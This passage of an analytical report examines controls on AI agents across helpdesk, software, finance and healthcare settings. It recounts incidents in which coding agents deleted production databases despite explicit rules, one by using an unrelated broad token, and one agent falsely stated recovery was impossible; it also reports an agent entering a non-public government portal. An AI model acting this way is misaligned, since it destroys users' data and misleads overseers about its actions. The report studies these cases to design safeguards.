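| Give a contractor read access to the payroll folder | High | The access, but not the disclosure | Yes, in a minute | 2 or 3 |

The payroll request is borderline because Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1 and permission modifications in Tier 3, and this request is both. A request for access to the canteen's menu folder could stay in Tier 1, but a mistake with payroll would expose everybody's salary, which points to Tier 3. A person can review the request quickly and well, so Tier 2 is also defensible if the approver is responsible for the payroll data. An IT engineer can tell whether the change will work but may not know whether the contractor should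 see salaries.

Ticket type is therefore too coarse a category for access requests, and scoring them by the data involved would be safer. The company could also make the mailbox task safer by splitting it in two. The agent could disable the account at once, which is easy to undo, and a person could delete the mail a year later.

The agent also sorts the tickets, so it could treat a payroll request as routine. Whether that request would go through depends on whether software enforces the tiers or only the agent's instructions do, and Dayos doesn't say which.

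The case study also gives no error rate. It is Dayos's own account of a platform it sells. It reports that the switch took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, but neither result measures safety. To judge whether the tiers work, a customer would need to know how many audited actions were wrong, how many tickets the agent misfiled and how often engineers rejected its proposals. Dayos could probably provide at least the first figure, since its reviewer audits the agent's records.

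Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes enforcement more explicitly in its contribution to the framework. It uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow, and the agent never receives salaries or bank details. An agent that misread its task still couldn't exceed those limits, but Terminal 3 gives no error rate for payments within them.

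### What NIST and ISO add, and what nobody has to do

An American company would more likely start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. This voluntary framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Because it covers all kinds of AI, a company can use one procedure for both its credit-scoring model and its support agent. But it predates today's agents and doesn't specify which tickets an agent may close. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for the framework to be revised.

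ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and internal audits a company uses to manage its AI. The standard is voluntary too, but it adds an outside check because an independent auditor can certify that a company meets it. A certificate shows a buyer that the company has these procedures and follows them, but not how often a particular agent makes mistakes.

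NIST's newer work deals with agents directly. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines to inform standards written by industry, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. In February, NIST promised guidelines in the following months in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The identity work has since produced a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October.

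There are ten of these tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access that the company can revoke. The agent should also leave a record that it can't alter. Much of this matches IMDA's advice, but NIST could add a common technical basis, so that a company doesn't have to build its own arrangement for each vendor's agents. That is some way off, because NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide.

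NIST also plans to extend its incident response guidance to autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It has already issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as guidance for developers who train and evaluate frontier models, not for companies that run a support desk.

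These frameworks are all voluntary. IMDA's doesn't require Dayos to publish an error rate, and NIST's doesn't require a company to report that its agent gave a contractor access to the payroll folder. A framework can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. IMDA encourages this by advising companies to agree with their suppliers on duties for security, performance and data protection. If a supplier can't offer enough control, IMDA advises reducing what the agent does. Such contracts help companies with bargaining power, but an employee whose salary leaks isn't a party to them.

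A company's controls also don't extend to other organisations' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. Dayos alone governs its support desk, but if its agent began dealing with a supplier's agent, Dayos couldn't inspect or stop that agent. Reid and colleagues find gaps in coordination that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. According to IMDA, the drug maker MSD avoids some of this problem by confining the agents in its suppliers' software to that software by default.

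### Why developers find controls hard to choose

Companies that want to follow this advice still have to turn it into software. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had worked on the risks of agents, most often for customer support and IT. Each developer ranked five risks to their product, then drew a bow-tie diagram of one that their team had tried to reduce. The diagram shows the risk in the middle, its causes and the controls that prevent them on one side, and its consequences and the controls that limit them on the other.

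Many controls took away something the developers wanted. Fifteen developers had limited the agent's freedom to adapt, for instance by giving it a predefined workflow, and twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work, which continues after launch because new attacks keep appearing. IMDA's preference for fixed rules in software is sound, but such rules can remove the flexibility that made a company want an agent. Some tasks, such as a password reset, may not need that flexibility or an agent at all, and IMDA says that ordinary fixed workflows suit some jobs better.

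A company can keep more of the flexibility if a second model checks the agent's work. Fourteen of the developers had added a check on the agent's actions, often a second model. However, 17 worried that the controls were themselves inconsistent, since many also run on language models. One said such a check means "introducing another point of failure".

Ten developers struggled even to assess the risk. One, who worked on a legal agent, said there was almost no way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Another couldn't get enough examples from the client's own field. Without known correct answers, a team can't measure how often the agent errs, so it can't tell whether a control has helped. The developer of an IT agent set a minimum score of 80%, saying anything lower meant the agent was "actively harming your system". That minimum is low for long jobs. If the 80% applied to each step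 and errors were independent, a five-step job would succeed about one time in three.

Fifteen developers also had little control over risks in parts that other teams had built, or saw those risks as someone else's responsibility. One team had to work around a vulnerability in another team's tool because the other team didn't consider fixing it a priority.

All 35 developers worked for the same company, and Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience addressing such risks, so developers elsewhere may be less prepared. The counts also include only developers who raised a subject in an interview. Nine described limits on the data and tools their agents could access, but the other 26 may have had limits they didn't mention.

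Some had tried to make every action reversible, but two pointed out that this isn't always possible. Dayos's Tier 1 depends on reversibility. In one case, a security team flagged a developer's IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which contains every other folder and file on a machine.

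## Company use: coding agents that destroyed production data

Software companies normally keep production, the system that customers use, separate from the copy where programmers try out changes, so that mistakes in the copy don't affect customers. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production data while working on something else. In each case, the company's founder had given the agent written rules against such actions, and eventually got the data back.

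### Replit's agent breaks a freeze

Replit is a browser-based service whose agent builds software from plain-language descriptions, so people who can't program can use it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was on his ninth day of building an app with it when the agent deleted the production database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduce his posts about the incident, and SaaStr later published its own account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

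Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing may change, and a standing directive read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Some of these may not have concerned the freeze, because The Register quotes Lemkin on them just after describing a separate error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

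The app had only one database, and the agent's working session connected directly to its live records. Lemkin's team had assumed that the development version used a separate database, and SaaStr accepts some of the blame for that. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned empty results. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent identified the command as "npm run db:push", which programmers typically use to make a database's structure match the code and run routinely on test databases.

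According to the agent's replies, records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were lost. The agent also wrote, incorrectly, that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore a database and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. He could have checked the claim sooner, since Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes (The Stack, 2025).

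A language model that has to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account, which may not match what caused the action. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (Tom's Hardware) quotes messages in which the agent used the phrase "panicked instead of thinking". Much of the press coverage said that the agent had lied. Neither description explains much. Masad attributed the false claim about rollback to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation. After an accident, a company needs a source for the facts other than the agent. Even the figures for the lost records, which SaaStr repeats, appear to come from the agent.

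Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. That weekend, Replit began introducing separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described as a beta version. Masad also promised access to the missing documentation and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss work without changing anything. Replit's current documentation describes the separation as standard, with the agent's sessions connecting to the development database and the published app using the production database. Owners can also restore the production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

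Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze either. Separate test and production databases confine the damage to test data even when an agent ignores instructions.

### PocketOS and a token in the wrong file

The 2026 case is unusually well documented because the customer, PocketOS, and its hosting company both published accounts that include the command that did the damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

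PocketOS already kept its test environment, called staging, separate from production, which Lemkin's app did not. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a mismatch between credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for a token (a password for software) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage anywhere in the account. The agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request to Railway's API (the interface through which programs give the host commands), which Crane says took nine seconds.

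Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

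The data was back by 27 April, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own. He adds that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Because nobody could find a backup, the backups did not help rental desks on Saturday morning.

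Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. One forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the data through a request to Railway's API, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden commands will leave gaps like this. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which broke a rule against guessing. Both agents could quote their rules afterwards, which suggests that they still had access to them, unlike the instruction that Summer Yue's email agent apparently lost.

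### Was it the agent or its permissions?

Accounts of the PocketOS deletion differ on the cause. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Abdelwahab also stresses the decision. He writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that Railway's API honoured an authenticated request as it would have for any script. But he acknowledges that the token had more access than the work required.

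Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and calls Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they were built into its architecture. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) also reports that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He complains that Railway let one request delete live data without confirmation, kept the backups in the same volume and offered no way to restrict a token.

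Abdelwahab disputes the last point. He says Railway already had tokens restricted to a workspace or a single project, though the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts can be true, because those restrictions limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted a limit on what it can do. To manage the production project's domains, he would have needed a token that worked there, and even one restricted to that project would apparently have let the agent delete its storage. Railway did have a login method with finer permissions, but designed it for outside apps. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by a customer, sungkhum, another participant also wished for scoped keys.

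The Replit incident caused less argument. Lemkin's first posts were mostly about the agent's disobedience, while Masad treated the deletion as something the system should have made impossible. SaaStr's later account came close to Masad's view and called the shared database "the biggest issue".

The case for blaming permissions is stronger than the case for blaming the models, because someone could have discovered beforehand that a development session reached live records, or that a token for domains could delete storage. Both agents took a step that nobody had requested, so a better model might have avoided either accident. But Crane was already paying for what he considered the best model on the market, and he could not have known it would fail that Friday. Most of the two companies' repairs concerned access and recovery.

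### The earliest control that would have worked

| Step | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make no changes without permission | Do a routine task in staging, without guessing or running destructive commands |
| Credential | A session with direct access to the live database | An account-wide token in an unrelated file |
| Irreversible action | A database command on live records | One API request, with immediate effect |
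| Backup | A rollback that worked, despite the agent's claim | A three-month-old copy, until the host recovered the data |
| Earliest system-level control that would have stopped it | Separate test and live databases | A token that had expired or could only change domains |

Separate development and production databases slow development because someone has to repeat each structural change on the live database, a step called migration. When Replit used a single database, these changes took effect everywhere at once. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes how Replit automated migration with conventional software that applies fixed rules. This restores much of the speed, but a harmful structural change could still reach production if the owner publishes it without checking.

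The PocketOS incident shows that separating staging from production also depends on credentials. A scheme that sorts tasks by risk, like Dayos's, might well have put a routine staging job in a low tier, yet the agent could reach production from there. A short-lived token would probably have expired before the agent found it. But short-lived tokens require somebody to log in again for each domain change, which takes perhaps a minute, and unattended scripts need a way to renew their access. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects to open. It can't protect a customer who leaves an old, broad token on the same computer, because an agent can use that token instead.

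Delayed deletion would have helped at a later stage. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. The delay adds hardly any work, though the company pays for two more days of storage and data that someone wants deleted is kept longer. The service would still have gone down, but Crane was contacting Railway's executives within ten minutes, so he could have undone the deletion that afternoon.

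However, a company that is closed at weekends might not notice a Friday afternoon deletion until Monday, after the two-day delay has ended. The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. If an agent empties the database inside the volume, as Replit's did, there is no deleted volume to restore. Abdelwahab's assurance that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is true only of the method this agent used.

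A backup protects against both kinds of loss if it is stored separately from the production data and the agent has no credentials for it. It doesn't slow daily work, but restoring from it takes time and loses any data added since the last copy. With a nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, rather than the three months missing from the copy it had. Companies also need to practise restoring their backups, or they may not discover that one doesn't work until they need it.

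Crane would require confirmation before any destructive action, for example by having someone type the volume's name or answer a text message. The text message is the better option, as long as the agent can't read the phone, because an agent could type the name itself. But waiting for a reply would also hold up every script that deletes temporary storage overnight, so a company would have to exempt those scripts or have somebody awake to answer. Software must also enforce the confirmation step. Crane notes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict its agent to planning, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop.

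### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

An organisation that puts all these controls on its own agents can still have its systems breached by someone else's. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, didn't detect the breach. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing its agents' past runs, and about a month later, on 10 September, emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the delay from breach to notice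 at 84 days. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. If patient records had been disclosed, no backup could have reversed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. His government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation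 in 2027.

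## Finance: trading limits, bank supervision and AI agents

PocketOS and SaaStr could choose their own controls, but since 2011, American brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to put automatic limits on the orders they send. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, still lost more than $460 million after its software sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The software was a conventional program, but the limits Knight lacked would also have worked on bad orders from an AI agent.

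### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

After investigating, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the fault in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

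In July 2012 Knight installed a new function to replace the old Power Peg code, and reused the setting that had once switched that code on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

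The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. This left Knight with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion.

The SEC's market access rule required Knight to have controls "reasonably designed" to block such orders before they reached the market. They had to catch individual mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an implausible price or size. They also had to stop orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

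Knight had controls of both kinds, but neither could block the router's mistaken orders. Its main checks for mistaken orders came before the router, so they couldn't catch orders the router created. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Staff could watch the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but it raised no alarm, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

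If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Software could have enforced that limit, but a person watching a screen could not. Even a block that took a full minute to work would have held the positions to about $150 million. Knight would have lost about $10 million in that minute, at the rate it actually lost money.

The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

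Knight had dealt with the rule on paper. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate. Knight had also lost $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but didn't look for similar ones. A company that reviews its agents only by checking the controls it already has could miss a gap in the same way.

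Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### Supervisors apply old duties to agents

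The market access rule covers a broker's access to the market regardless of what software generates the orders, so it should apply to an AI agent that trades through a broker. Most of what agents do in finance has no such specific rule, so supervisors rely on general duties that firms already have.

On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. Firms must apply the existing rules to any AI they use, including AI from a supplier. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA will not let firms outsource responsibility to a vendor or a model.

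The two existing regimes that matter most are the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers and to support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally responsible for their part of the business. The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, leaves both unchanged, but A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the regulator to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

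The FCA wants firms to decide, before deploying an AI system, who owns it and when a person must intervene. Some firms added governance only after deployment, which left gaps in accountability, and staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator also distinguishes meaningful human oversight from a box-ticking exercise. Personally accountable executives have a reason to care about this distinction, but it doesn't specify how many payments one employee can properly check in an hour.

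In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has and which controls work in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank needs to know whether it is dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and should consider whether to accept its payment instructions. A technology company that offers a payment agent may need FCA authorisation.

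The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. This could be its most useful expectation. Companies such as Dayos publish no error rates for their agents, and a supervisor that collects near-miss reports from many firms can spot a recurring fault before it causes a large loss.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The figure applies only to those firms, not to the whole sector.

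In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to test and monitor the models they rely on. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to a bank's general risk management (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, 2026). The detailed guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that might act on the score.

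According to Guda and colleagues, the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, is the first to treat AI agents as a separate subject of supervision. In it, FINRA tells firms to consider guardrails that restrict what an agent can do, and holds them responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. Like the FCA's examples, the report makes clear who is accountable for an agent but leaves the firm to work out the limits.

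### An agent that checks credit applicants

Guda and colleagues worked out such limits for a lender. Their paper is a retrospective account of one US system that runs "know your customer" checks on applicants for a consumer credit product. One agent directs others that verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data and look up which checks the lender's policy requires. Before the agents were introduced, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and cases took a median of two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before.

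The researchers compared each of six threats from the security literature with the lender's legal obligations. They argue that regulation makes the consequences of all six more serious.

| Threat | What regulation adds |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | If planted text changes a credit decision, the reasons the lender gives the applicant may be false, which can itself break the law |
| Unclear identity and authority | Auditors object to access that no job justifies, and the lender must be able to trace who or what made a decision |
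| Missing audit trail | The lender must be able to reconstruct the main reasons for a refusal, even if no attack took place |
| Misuse of tools | The lender must show that the agent could not have gone beyond its task |
| Data in the wrong place | The lender must prove where customers' data went, including any sent to an outside model provider |
| Actions that bypass policy checks | The checkpoint for tool calls must block forbidden actions, allow human oversight and produce legal evidence |

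The paper doesn't estimate the cost of any of these. Its argument relies on the researchers' reading of the law and on the objections of the lender's auditors, and the audit records are confidential. The examples are still persuasive. The agents first ran under accounts with far more access than a single case needed, which was an audit problem even though nobody had misused the access. The system also logged its tool calls without linking them to the applicant's case, so auditors couldn't reliably trace what had led to a refusal. The team had to change every tool to include the case number in each call.

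Guda and colleagues also designed an automatic check that sends a case to a person if its records are incomplete. They prove that a case passes only if it met all their rules, such as using permitted tools and the current policy. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the checkpoint and that the records are accurate. They acknowledge that a complete record can still document a wrong decision, and they report no error rate for the decisions.

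One of the worst failures came from a safeguard that required a person to approve a new policy document before the agents could use it. The lender had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but until someone approved the document, the agents kept applying the old policy and put customers through checks they no longer needed. Internal audit, rather than the system's own monitoring, discovered this. Another safeguard required applicants to have both a working phone number and a working email address, which excluded the roughly one in nine who had only one of them. The lender judged a separate route for these applicants too expensive.

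The researchers conjecture that two controls, audit trails and least privilege, will carry over to other regulated sectors such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, but they leave testing this to future work. The conjecture is more plausible for least privilege, which doesn't depend on anything specific to finance, than for audit trails. An audit trail lets a lender find a wrongly refused applicant and reconsider, but it can do less for a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

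### A payment agent and its limits

Fixed limits protect money more easily than they protect an applicant's right to a fair decision, because software can count money. Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that pays suppliers from an account holding €800,000. On a normal day, the agent pays 30 invoices totalling €36,000. Following the logic of the market access rule, the wholesaler caps payments at €5,000 each and €50,000 in total per day, and the payment service enforces both caps.

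If B is the balance, c the cap per payment, n the number of payments, D the daily cap and d the number of calendar days before anyone stops the agent, then the most the wholesaler can lose is

L = min(B, n × c, d × D).

If a cap is missing, its term drops out. The table shows the worst case for a fault that starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed until Monday morning. It assumes that payments go through immediately, even at weekends, that the daily cap resets at midnight and that no money comes back.

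| Caps in force | Maximum loss on Friday | Maximum loss by Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| None | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| €5,000 per payment | €800,000, in 160 payments | €800,000 |
| €50,000 per day | €50,000, in one payment | €200,000 |
| Both | €50,000, in ten payments | €200,000 |

The cap per payment blocks some mistakes that the daily cap allows, though it doesn't reduce the maximum any further. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and pays a €480 invoice as €48,000, the payment fits under the daily cap and only the cap per payment blocks it. The weekend accounts for half of the €200,000, so the wholesaler could set the daily cap to zero on Saturdays and Sundays with little disruption. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent can also spend €100,000 in the few minutes before and after the reset. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this.

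The caps must count payments that are still waiting to go out, whereas Knight's position limits failed to count outstanding orders. They must also cover the account as a whole, because two agents with a €50,000 cap each can spend €100,000 between them. Caps can also delay legitimate payments. A genuine €12,000 invoice needs a person's approval, and a busy month-end may exceed the daily cap and leave suppliers waiting.

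The wholesaler can reduce the risk further by having the agent prepare payments without giving it the credentials to send them. Ordinary software releases a payment if the supplier, bank account and amount match an approved order, and a clerk decides on the rest. The agent must not be able to edit the orders or the suppliers' bank details, or it could make a false payment match. If the agent proposes ten wrong payments of €5,000 and these checks stop eight on average, the expected loss is €10,000. The maximum loss is still €50,000, because ten invoices from one convincing fake supplier might all get through.

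A stop control should cancel the agent's access at the payment service and hold any payments in the queue. If the agent sends a wrong €5,000 payment every minute, a clerk who stops it after five payments limits the loss to €25,000. At one payment a second, the agent reaches the daily cap in ten seconds, before anyone can react. The wholesaler should therefore also have software trigger the stop, for example after several rejected payments in a row. It should also give the clerk written authority to stop the agent without first finding the cause.

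A log the agent can't change should record each payment's invoice, amount and recipient, the rule that allowed it, and who or what released it. The log doesn't lower the maximum loss on the first day, and it matters most for losses that stay below the caps. A fake supplier that bills €500 every working day would collect about €125,000 in a year without coming near either limit, unless somebody compared the payments with the goods that arrived.

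## Healthcare: Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Prescription errors can be harder to reverse than wrong bank payments, because a patient can't take back a swallowed pill. Since December 2025, an AI agent built by Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, has handled requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. The state waived its licensing rules so that the agent could eventually do this without a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico story, described the program as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. But doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

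### What the state waived

American states allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Under a 2024 law, Utah can relax such a rule for one AI product for a limited time. To do so, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has to work with the agency that regulates the field, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this case, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

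The division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its agent renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also won't discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients can still sue. The waiver was for 12 months, ending in late October 2026 unless the state extended it, which it could do once for up to 12 more months.

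The right to sue is less useful if the company's terms exclude a claim. Becker's reported that Doctronic had malpractice insurance, which the agreement doesn't require, and that it holds the agent to the same standard as a physician. Yet in its terms of service, the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

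### What the agent may renew

A patient first opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The agent matches the name in the photo to the patient. Becker's reports that patients also confirm they are physically in Utah, whereas the agreement only limits the service to Utah residents.

The agent then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks the patient why they take the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers raise no concern, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a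 dose.

Complex cases and conflicting information also go to a doctor, and patients can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The original list had 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the memorandum, it left out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's says "pain management drugs" were also excluded, but the list included ibuprofen and several other ordinary painkillers, so the phrase presumably means opioids.

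The exclusion for laboratory monitoring does not cover every drug that doctors monitor with lab tests. The list of drugs the AI can renew includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself gives as an example of one for which a doctor would want recent kidney results. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust by blood tests.

### Autonomy after 250 patients

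The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages, according to how many patients the agent has handled.

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Becker's reported a different rule, under which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The list has nine classes, so this rule would require 2,250 reviews, while 250 patients spread across all nine would average about 28 per class.

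The statistics of small samples show why this matters. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent renewals is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that n clean reviews leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is large.

| Reviews without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
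| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% |

Even if doctors found no errors in the first phase, the agent could therefore still get 12 renewals wrong among the next 1,000 patients, who receive their medicine before any doctor checks the renewal. The evidence is much weaker for a drug class that few patients take. If only ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, the agent could make no errors with those ten and still get a quarter of later blood thinner renewals wrong. The calculation also misses any errors that the reviewing doctors don't recognise.

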